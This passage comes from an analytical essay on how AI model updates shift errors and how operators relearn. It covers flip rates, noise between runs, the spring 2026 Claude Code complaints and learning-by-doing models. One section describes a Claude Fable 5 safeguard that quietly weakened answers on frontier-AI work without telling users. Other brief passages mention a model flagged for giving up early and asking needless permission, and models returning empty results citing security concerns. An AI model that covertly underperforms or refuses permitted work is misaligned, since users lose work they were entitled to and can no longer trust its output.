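Some of these losses are questions the old model had only guessed correctly. Llama 3 got 951 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions right. If it either knew an answer or guessed among ten options, it knew about 723 and guessed another 228 correctly. A successor that guessed afresh would miss nine tenths of those 228, or 205, which is most of the 277 flips that Sheng and Lu counted. Real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the estimate explains why flip rates are so high on hard multiple-choice tests. GPQA is the extreme case, since the models scored close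 to the 25% expected from pure guessing. Operators lose little when a new model misses a question the old one guessed correctly, because they could never have relied on the guess.

Successive versions also share more errors than chance would predict. If Qwen 3's errors on MMLU-Pro had been independent of Qwen 2.5's, Qwen 3 would have missed about 56% of the questions Qwen 2.5 answered correctly, nearly twice the actual rate.

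### Change or chance

Language models vary from one run to the next, so testing each version once will show some results switching between pass and fail even if nothing has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, ran one coding model in two set-ups that differed only after the first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, the model passed in one run and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

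Average scores vary less between runs, but still enough to mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score on a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and many updates are announced on the basis of smaller gains.

Chance therefore lowers the compatibility score even of an unchanged system. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each case right on each run, a second run will fail 10% of the cases it passed in the first. Its score against itself is then 0.90, below the 0.96 in the example above. An update's score should be compared with the old version's score against its own rerun, not with 1. Chen and colleagues made a similar check on opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8%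 or 7.0%, depending on the version.

Repeated sampling separates the two better. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions ten times each and borrowed a test that psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved:

reliable change index = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and S is the typical size of a difference due to chance. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

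From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while performance reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably deteriorated on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while performance reliably improved on 15.3% of questions and reliably deteriorated on 12.7%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

Cacioli's threshold is lenient, however. For Llama, S was 0.085, so a change of two answers in ten was enough to count. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would meet that threshold by chance about half the time. S is so small because it is an average over all the questions, most of which the models always got right or always got wrong. The number of deteriorations for Qwen was also within the range that chance could produce, which Cacioli estimated by shuffling the version labels. But half of the Qwen questions that changed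 did so by nine answers in ten or more, which rarely happens by chance. The safest reading is that many questions really did change in both directions, but fewer than the percentages suggest.

Comparing single runs is a poor way to detect changes. A one-run comparison missed 179 (42%) of the 425 Llama questions that had reliably changed, and 83 (25%) of the 329 changes it reported were not reliable.

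### How far small models are a guide

Many operators use much stronger commercial models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 questions 50 times. They called a question reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. When they shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, they almost never detected a change with this procedure.

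| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4→5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4→5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4→5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5→5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5→5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
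| GPT-5.5→5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Large models, like small ones, show both gains and losses after an update, even when the average rises. Single runs are also weak evidence for large models. Across these updates and a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, comparing one randomly chosen answer per version showed 175 flips from right to wrong. Only 87 of them were reliable regressions, and 8 were on questions where the new version was reliably better. The same comparison missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions.

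The size of the losses carries over less well from small models to larger ones. Xu and Wu's single-answer figures imply a negative flip rate of about 6% on the knowledge questions for each of the two consecutive updates, compared with 25% to 29% for the small models on MMLU-Pro. The tests differ, and the small models had to answer without reasoning first, so scale may not be the only cause of the gap. Stronger models also don't have low rates on every kind of task. On instruction following, the implied rate for the update from GPT-5.5 to Sol is about 24%, as bad as most of the small-model results.

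Both sets of figures probably overstate what happens in routine work. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They rejected MMLU-Pro because the GPT models still had such mixed results on only 2 of 30 sampled questions. An operator whose tasks are easy for both versions will see fewer flips, though each one may be harder to catch because nobody expects it.

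### The same update under different instructions

How far an update moves the errors also depends on the operator's instructions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model, and counted the cases where the old version matched the human grade and the new one did not.

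The study describes its rates as shares of the old version's correct grades, but they are consistent with its accuracy figures only if they are shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade in 56% to 60% of cases and GPT-5 Mini in 36% to 39%, so the newer model must have gotten wrong at least 36% of the cases the older one got right, more than the 28.0% reported. Dividing each rate by the old version's accuracy gives an approximate negative flip rate.

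| Update | Regressions as a share of all grades | Approximate negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini→GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5→3 | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3→3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1→3.5 | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini Flash 3.7→3.8 | 2.3% | 5% |

The correction matters most for Llama because Llama 3 was right less than a quarter of the time and had few successes to lose. Without the correction, Llama looks about as stable as Gemini Flash Lite. The Gemini Flash update at the bottom came late in a run of four releases between May and September 2026, and it suggests that small updates within one generation can preserve nearly everything. Some of the 2.3% may be noise, since the researchers reran the Gemini models to check that their averages were stable but did not report how often individual grades changed.

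These rates come from a short prompt that asks for a grade directly. The researchers also tried a longer procedure in which the model scores a passage against a list of questions. With the longer procedure, the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 11.5% of grades instead of 4.8%, and the move to GPT-5 Mini broke 11.5% instead of 28.0%. On one of the two sets of search results, GPT-5 Mini was 20 points less accurate than its predecessor with the short prompt but 6 points more accurate with the longer procedure, so two companies using different prompts could correctly report opposite effects from the same update.

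The types of new errors also varied with the instructions. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify several thousand regressions in the Gemini Flash family. With the short prompt, the most common fault (31%) was giving too much weight to one keyword or side topic. With the longer procedure, a third of the regressions came from grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and another 18% had a final score that contradicted the model's own sound reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of these classifications by hand, so the percentages are rough, but operators can still check for scores that contradict the reasoning.

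### Errors of form and conduct

An update can break work that depends on a model even when the model's knowledge is intact. The small trial by Chishti and colleagues found several such changes among Claude models. When some of the input for structured data was missing, Haiku 3.5 produced the data anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result and cited security concerns. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised, which matters if other software is written to catch a particular type. Some models added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code.

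Each of these could disrupt a product, and a general accuracy score might not reflect any of them. But each prompt was run only three to five times, so some of the apparent differences between models may be due to chance.

Xu and Wu's larger sample supports the general point. They scored the instruction-following test twice, once strictly, to match the needs of software that requires an exact format, and once loosely, allowing small departures. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all of the decline was in exact compliance, much as with GPT-4's code in 2023.

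An agent's new errors can be wrong actions rather than wrong statements. Toloka, a company that ranks AI models, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows. According to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the newer models did better on most public tests of agents but worse on these workflows in every matched configuration. In the workflows Toloka examined that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were unneeded actions, such as creating duplicate records, or wrong values written to a record. The agents almost never failed to find the right information. Toloka ran these tests itself on private tasks, so outsiders can't check the results. If the results are right, a team used to checking whether the agent had found the correct customer would need to check what it did afterwards.

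### Predicting which cases will flip

Operators would have less to relearn after an update if they could tell which answers it had put at risk. New errors might plausibly fall where the old version was already unsure. Sheng and Lu tested this by ranking the questions the old version had answered correctly by its confidence in each answer. When they compared an answer that became wrong with one that stayed right, the old version had been less confident in the one that became wrong 74% to 84% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance would be 50%. On the HumanEval programming tasks, the figure was between 44% and 64%. An operator's sense that the old version was unreliable on a certain kind of case is therefore some warning of new errors on multiple-choice questions, but almost none on code.

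Sheng and Lu then tried other warning signals. The new version's own confidence worked best for multiple choice and simple mathematics. For code and harder mathematics, measuring how differently the two versions rated each word of the same text often helped. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The signals also weakened when the predictor was no longer given which old answers had been correct, information an operator usually lacks too. On MMLU-Pro, the score for the new version's confidence as a signal fell from 82–85% to 59–63% on the same scale.

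Operators could use a warning signal to choose which requests go back to the old version, but the old version also fails on cases that the new one has fixed. In the 1,000-case example, sending 100 random cases back would repair 3.6 negative flips on average and give up 6.6 improvements, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points. To raise accuracy, the signal must select cases that include more negative flips than improvements.

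Sheng and Lu tried it on three updates, sending back the 10% of requests that looked riskiest by a comparison of the two versions.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Repaired using the new version's confidence instead | Change in accuracy from the comparison signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2→2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3→3.1, short programs (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
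| Gemma 1.1→2, short programs (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma trial produced a clear gain, about three more problems solved on a test of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to choose them beforehand. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial API generally don't have. The method also works only while the old version is still available.

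## Whether people notice an update and how they relearn

Most operators can't calculate warning signals of this kind. They learn of an update from a notice, if the provider sends one, or from odd results in their own work. Researchers can test how well people notice updates by changing an AI system partway through an experiment.

### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues did this in a 150-round version of the assembly-line game. Marvin, the simulated AI, started out right 80% of the time and erred on objects with a certain pair of features, such as blue squares. At round 75 the researchers raised its accuracy to 85% and divided the players into three groups:

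- For one group the error boundary stayed where it was, and Marvin simply made fewer mistakes.
- For the compatible group the boundary shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. Large blue squares became safe, and nothing that had been safe became risky.
- For the incompatible group the new boundary included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

Players in the compatible group did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Players in the incompatible group did worse than those with no update, even though their Marvin was now more accurate, because they had to learn a new boundary and made mistakes while learning it.

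The payoffs explain why players lost more while relearning than the update was worth. At 4 cents for each correct recommendation accepted, a player who knew the boundary perfectly earned 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round before the update and could earn at most 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update was therefore worth 15 cents to a player who relearned instantly, which is less than the 16 cents a player lost by accepting a single new error.

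A player who never relearned could lose nearly all her earnings. Suppose all of Marvin's new errors fell on objects she used to accept. She would still accept 80% of all objects, with Marvin right on 65% of the total and wrong on 15%, so she would earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. After a compatible update, she could carry on without noticing the change and still earn 3.2 cents. Bansal and colleagues made mistakes expensive to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong acceptance had cost only 4 cents, the same 15-cent benefit would have covered three wrong acceptances.

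Long experience can make relearning slower. Suppose an operator has seen a system get 196 of 200 cases of one kind right, and an update then lowers its success rate on such cases to half. If she adds the new results to the old ones, her estimate takes 120 more cases to fall to 80% ((196 + 60) ÷ (200 + 120) = 0.8), the level at which accepting the system's answers was no longer worthwhile in the game. A colleague with an equally high opinion based on only 10 cases gets there after 6. An operator who knows that the version changed can set the old record aside, but one who doesn't know has a sensible reason to treat each new failure as bad luck. In practice, a run of failures may alarm her sooner than this calculation suggests, but only if she recognizes them as failures.

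### Telling two face recognition models apart

Players in the game saw after every choice whether Marvin had been right. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) studied people who had to judge that for themselves. Its 252 online participants tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. A face recognition model ranked the most similar faces in a database, and the participant decided which of them, if any, showed the same person. Each participant did this eight times. Each time, the software randomly selected either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its 2021 successor, and participants weren't told which.

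The old model returned 378 faces per search on average and the new one 20. In the researchers' own benchmark, the old model found 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy and decided whether it was the same model as in the previous search. The screen showed them the number of results and the response time for both searches.

Participants were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons. They were right 57.0% of the time when the model had changed and 38.4% of the time when it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at spotting a change than its absence. A simpler reading is that participants tended to answer "different", since they reported a change more often when there was none (61.6%) than when there was one (57.0%). Someone who answered "different" every time would have scored about 56%.

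Participants could overlook the difference between 378 results and 20 because nearly every search also used a new portrait. A participant whose results dropped from 300 to 15 could not tell whether the model had changed or the new face was less common. Operators have the same difficulty at work, where new cases arrive along with new versions. In the study, neither the number of results nor the response time predicted participants' answers, even though the researchers slowed some searches to 12 seconds. Participants relied on their own impressions of accuracy, although the paper reports the direction of that effect differently in two places.

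On average, participants sensed the difference in quality, rating the new model at 34 and the old one at 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. With the new model, they also spent 17 seconds less on each search and looked through about 12 fewer results. Those who believed the model had changed scrolled through only two more results and otherwise worked as before, so even a correct suspicion would have led to little extra checking.

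The better model helped participants only a little by the paper's measure. They found 62.6% of the correct matches among the new model's results and 56.1% among the old one's, and they accepted wrong faces about equally often with both. However, this measure excludes matches that the model never showed them. Multiplying the participants' rate by the model's own rate on the benchmark gives a rough estimate of the share of all matches they found, which rises from 30% (0.54 × 0.561) to 48% (0.76 × 0.626). The estimate is rough because the benchmark and the participants' searches don't cover exactly the same cases, but the unannounced improvement probably did more good than the paper suggests. The experiment doesn't show how people would have fared if the new model had been worse, or if they had used the old one for a year instead of a few minutes.

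### Explaining what changed

Mohanty and colleagues also followed people who knew the old model well. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits, added the new model in April 2023 and gave users a button to switch between the two. Ten active users each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary. They knew which model was new but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and wanted both for the other 19.

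The users soon formed folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works based on their own experience. These theories differed. One user thought the new model looked at hairstyles first, another thought it concentrated on eyes and noses, and a third thought it focused on facial hair. Two believed that the old model paid special attention to headgear. One concluded that the new model could read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to respond. One of them explained that the old model produced far more results, which was true.

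A mistaken theory can do harm because people use it to predict the next case. The user who thought the model could read might search more confidently with captioned photographs and give up too early on ones without captions. Ten hobbyists are too few to show how common such theories are, but they were experienced users comparing two clearly labelled models, so experience and clear labels don't guarantee that people avoid them.

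Some users learned about the models without needing a theory. One tested the new model on photographs already known to show the same person from different angles, and it nearly always found the match. Another noticed that the old model ranked one face second while the new one left it out. The user could see this negative flip because both models had searched for the same face, which meant that the difference in results came from the model.

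### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Users of commercial products can seldom switch back to the old version. In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that the programming assistant had got worse, and they argued for weeks about whether this was true. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to the lower reasoning effort, the bug that erased earlier reasoning and the limit on the length of answers.

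| Change | In effect | Models | Users most exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning erased at every turn | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anyone coding with these models |

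InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the assistant and which features they used. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. From 26 March, a colleague who returned to a session after lunch could have found that the assistant repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Users who compared notes would have contradicted one another even if their accounts were all accurate.

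Some users also reached their usage limits sooner, for several reasons. Anthropic believes the bug was one, because erasing the reasoning forced the software to process old text again. VentureBeat reported that on the day the bug shipped, Anthropic also announced that limits would run out faster during busy weekday hours. Earlier in March, Anthropic had shortened how long the software stored some processed text, and one user blamed that for higher consumption. The announcement about busy hours gave customers an official explanation for reaching their limits early, so they had little reason to suspect a bug.

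Anthropic's own staff missed the problems too. They began looking into complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The length limits had caused no drop in any score during several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the loss only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

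The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo argued that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February, and that it stopped early more often, favoured the simplest fix and began editing code before studying it. TechRadar reported that an automatic check, which flagged the model for giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission, went from no alerts in early March to about 10 a day.

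Laurenzo linked the decline to a 12 February update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this update affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a 9 February change that made "adaptive thinking" the default for Opus 4.6. Another Anthropic employee said that changes to the displayed summaries had distorted some users' measurements of how much the model was thinking.

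Cherny's reply was correct about the effort setting but incomplete, because the bug was still erasing reasoning when he wrote it around 6 April. Laurenzo seems to have been right that the assistant behaved differently but probably wrong about the main cause, like the photograph users who drew false conclusions from sound observations. The early-March jump in alerts fits the lower effort setting well. The decline that Laurenzo dated to February came before all three changes in Anthropic's account, so adaptive thinking, a change in the team's work or a flaw in the measure may explain it.

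Other evidence was weaker. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second place to tenth. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, objected that the earlier result covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had dropped by only 2.2 points, mostly because of one invented answer in a test that nobody had repeated, so the drop could easily be chance.

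By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active when BridgeMind made its announcement. The bug had ended on 10 April, and the length limits did not arrive until the 16th. Some individual subscribers may still have had the lower effort setting, since the program's change log entry for 7 April, as VentureBeat described it, lists only business customers and paying API users. Still, the public argument peaked in a week when the product had probably recovered for many users, and people were reacting to earlier experiences and to each other's posts.

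While they waited for Anthropic's explanation, observers offered their own. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggested that users might be getting used to a tool that had once seemed magical, and so noticing its flaws more. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reported that users had assumed they were at fault. The fault in the software was real, and either explanation would have led an operator to ignore it, though both are reasonable guesses when software has not got worse. Some users told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's responses had made them feel "gaslit".

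A dialog box notified users of the lower effort setting, and Anthropic later added startup reminders and a more visible control, but users still complained that the program felt less intelligent. Many had presumably seen the notice and never connected it with the poor results.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Users of Claude Code could in principle have found out through careful testing what had changed. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that users were not supposed to see. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or the systems that train them. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, by contrast, went to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

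In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original description from the system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with a model. For these requests, Fable 5 would keep answering rather than hand over to another model, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

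Many accounts got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found the model quietly passing requests to a lesser one. The original description ruled that out, and Anthropic's later remedy was to pass requests to a lesser model with a notice. Willison credits the discovery to Jonathon Ready, who found the passage in a 319-page document. Reading the documentation is a more dependable way to learn about a hidden limit than using the model, because an operator who receives a mediocre answer can't tell whether the provider weakened it.

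According to Fortune, critics told Anthropic that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. The company changed its policy within two days of the launch. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which had let the company launch quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal.

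Visibility did not satisfy everyone. Fortune reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, thought the leading laboratory should let everyone else use its best model but refrain from using it for frontier research itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. Both objections are about who may use the model and for what, but the notice alone greatly helps an operator who has to learn where the model fails. Without it, an engineer who got poor advice on a training system might wrongly conclude that Fable 5 was weak at such work or that the question had been badly put.

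The 0.03% figure understated the problem for those affected. If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The true share was probably lower, since organisations that build frontier models are likely to be heavy users, but it would still have been far too high for them to dismiss as rare.

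The frequency of visible handovers also varied greatly with the work. At launch, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, triggered a handover to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the attempt. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, compared with 88.0% for the same model without the extra safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Outside testers counted handovers differently. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw them on about 8% of its tasks and included them in its score, while Vals AI published one set of scores with Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. An operator needs to know how handovers were counted in a score and how often her own work triggers the classifiers.

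### Missed changes and false alarms

Operators can miss a real change and keep relying on the system where it now fails, as the doctor with the readmission classifier did. They can also see a change where there is none, discard knowledge that is still correct and spend days on new checks. More suspicious operators miss fewer changes but raise more false alarms. The participants in the face recognition experiment, who often answered "different", made many mistakes of both kinds.

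More evidence reduces both. Suppose a team wants to find out whether its success rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂ after an update. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real fall of that size. The standard formula for the number of tasks it must check on each version is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in success rate | Tasks to check on each version | Days on each version at 50 tasks a day |
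| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | just over 1 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 4 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 | 35 |

A team this size would notice the largest fall within two days. It could not reliably detect a 3-point fall in the four days that Claude Code's length limits were in place. A provider with many customers can detect such a fall quickly if it collects the right results, but Anthropic's tests didn't at first cover what had gone wrong.

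The 5% chance of a false alarm also matters when many people are comparing results. If a model has not changed and a million users each compare this month's results with last month's, about 50,000 will find a statistically significant difference, and about half of them will see a decline. These 25,000 people can post convincing figures without having made any calculation error. Most users don't run a formal test, so the number who feel that the model is worse may be much larger.

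This may help explain a series of complaints in which nobody found a fault. In 2024 users insisted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less capable, and Anthropic replied that it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it, as The Decoder reported. New complaints still deserve attention, even after earlier false alarms. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observed that such complaints often prove unfounded, but described one that was correct. In August 2025 a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, with no change to the model's weights.

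Operators need far fewer cases if they run the same ones on both versions, as the photograph users did. Suppose that in every 100 cases, the new version fails 4 that the old one got right and gets 1 right that the old one failed, so the success rate falls from 90% to 87%. Operators can then ignore the 95 cases on which the versions perform alike and compare only the losses with the gains. They need about 430 cases for the same confidence, instead of about 1,770 on each version. They also need access to the old version, or a record of its answers from before the update.

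## How much experience survives a change of technology

Comparing two versions on the same cases shows an operator what has changed, but not how much of her experience with the old version will still help her with the new one. Economists studied this problem in factories long before AI products began changing every few months, because workers who move to a better machine lose some of the skill they had on the old one.

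### A model of learning and switching

*The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1994) models one person who learns about a technology by using it. For example, suppose an editor decides how many minutes to spend checking each page of machine translation. She lets errors through if she spends too few and wastes time if she spends too many. The right number varies from page to page around an average that is fixed for each version of the translation system. She doesn't know this average, but after each page she finds out how many minutes it needed.

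In the model, the result of each use is 1 − (y − z)², where z is her choice and y is the choice that would have been best. She does best by choosing her current estimate of the average. Her uncertainty, x, is the variance of her belief about the average. The observation noise, v, is the variance of single pages around it. If pages differ a lot, one page reveals little about the average. By Bayes' rule, each use adds 1/v to the precision of her estimate, 1/x, so her uncertainty after T uses is:

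vx ÷ (v + Tx)

If v and x are both 1 at the start, her uncertainty falls to 0.5 after one page and 0.1 after nine.

An update then changes the average. Jovanovic and Nyarko let the new average depend partly on the old one and partly on a random change, which turns her uncertainty from x into:

ax + s

Here a is the carry-over, the share of the operator's uncertainty about the old version that also applies to the new one, and s is the size of the jump, the uncertainty that the switch adds. If a is 1 and s is 0, the two versions are the same for her purposes, and she keeps everything she has learned. If a is 0, the versions are unrelated, and she starts the new one with uncertainty s whether she was an expert or a novice on the old one.

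If versions keep arriving after the same number of uses, her uncertainty settles into a cycle. It falls while she uses a version and jumps back up at the switch. With a = 1 and v = 1, the level b at the start of each version must satisfy b = b ÷ (1 + Tb) + s, which gives:

b = [s + √(s² + 4s/T)] ÷ 2

The table shows the cycle for s = 0.1.

| Uses of each version | Uncertainty at the start | Uncertainty at the end |
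| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If the editor uses each version 100 times instead of 10, her uncertainty falls by about 85% at the end of a version but by only a third at the start. More use cannot bring her starting uncertainty below s, which is 0.1 here, because even someone who knew the old version perfectly would not know what the update had changed. A newcomer whose uncertainty is 1 would reach 0.1 after nine uses of the new version, so the editor's years with earlier versions help her at most as much as nine uses of the latest one would.

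The same arithmetic applies to the choice between following every release and pinning one version. An operator who follows six releases in a row and uses each ten times has an average uncertainty of 0.10. A colleague who stays on one version for all 60 uses and then jumps six releases at once (s = 0.6) starts each version with an uncertainty of 0.62, ends at 0.02 and averages 0.07. For her first five uses after a jump, she is more uncertain than the first operator ever is, but most of the time she knows her version better. Pinning therefore suits an operator who can check everything closely for a short time after each jump. The calculation leaves out whatever she loses by using an older and perhaps weaker version.

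Using an intermediate release still helps with the next one. Suppose two people both have an uncertainty of 0.2 about the current version. One uses it ten more times, while the other moves to the next version and uses that ten times. When both reach the version after that, the first starts with an uncertainty of 0.27 and the second with 0.18. Jovanovic and Nyarko proved that the person who moves earlier is always better prepared if a is at least 1. If a is below 1, staying can be better preparation for someone who starts out knowing very little.

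### Where the model fits AI failures badly

Jovanovic and Nyarko were not writing about AI, and the numbers above only illustrate how experience might build up and disappear. In their model, every use is informative, so the editor learns something about the average from any page. But an operator who sees ten correct answers learns almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in 2,000 cases. Such a failure either happens or doesn't, so she can't learn about it gradually as she can about an average.

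The person in the model also learns what the best choice would have been, whatever she chose. Real operators often don't, just as an editor who skips a page never learns how much checking it needed, so T should count only cases with feedback. If an operator gets feedback on one case in ten, 100 uses put her in the second row of the table instead of the third.

Even in work with good feedback, the simple model can predict faster learning than actually occurs. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) compared their theory with twelve real learning processes in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*. Surgeons who did several operations a week were still improving after hundreds of them, long after someone with a single unknown to learn would have stopped. They first tried correlating the noise across successive cases, which slowed learning about the unknown but not the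 growth in productivity. They then modeled the work as several decisions whose results are multiplied together, so that a mistake in one lowers the value of all the others.

Learning takes much longer when a person has more decisions to learn. With noise of 0.1 and a starting uncertainty of 0.5, someone with one decision to learn gets within 10% of the best attainable result after one use, while someone with ten such decisions needs 11 uses. An AI agent that searches, writes and changes records gives its operator many things to learn, so the table above probably understates how long recovery takes after an update.

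The model's most important omission may be the silent update. In the model, the operator knows when she has switched and becomes less confident. An operator who isn't told about an update stays as confident as before. In the last row of the table, she would think her uncertainty was 0.01 when it was really 0.11, and would give her next observation about a tenth of the weight it deserved. In the first row, she would think it was 0.27 when it was 0.37, which is a much smaller error in proportion. Long experience therefore again makes relearning slower.

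### Why an expert may refuse to switch

An operator who does know about an update may have good reason to avoid it. Suppose a new version multiplies the value of every result by 1.2, but the operator has to learn to use it. Let a = 0.5, v = 0.3 and s = 0.14. The expected result is 1 − x − v on the old version and 1.2 × (1 − ax − s − v) on the new one.

| Person | Uncertainty about the old version | Expected result if she stays | Expected result if she switches |
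| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The expert does better by staying with the old version, at least on the next case, because switching would lose her skill worth more than the improvement. The novice has little skill to lose, and half of her uncertainty about the old version doesn't apply to the new one.

If the novice and the expert each look only one case ahead and an equally large improvement arrives every time, the novice will keep switching, and her results will rise from 0.49 to 0.70 and then 0.86. The expert never switches, so her results can't rise above 0.70 however well she learns the old version. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) describes this kind of overtaking, in which someone stays with one technology for good because she is so skilled at it, and a person who started out less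 productive passes her.

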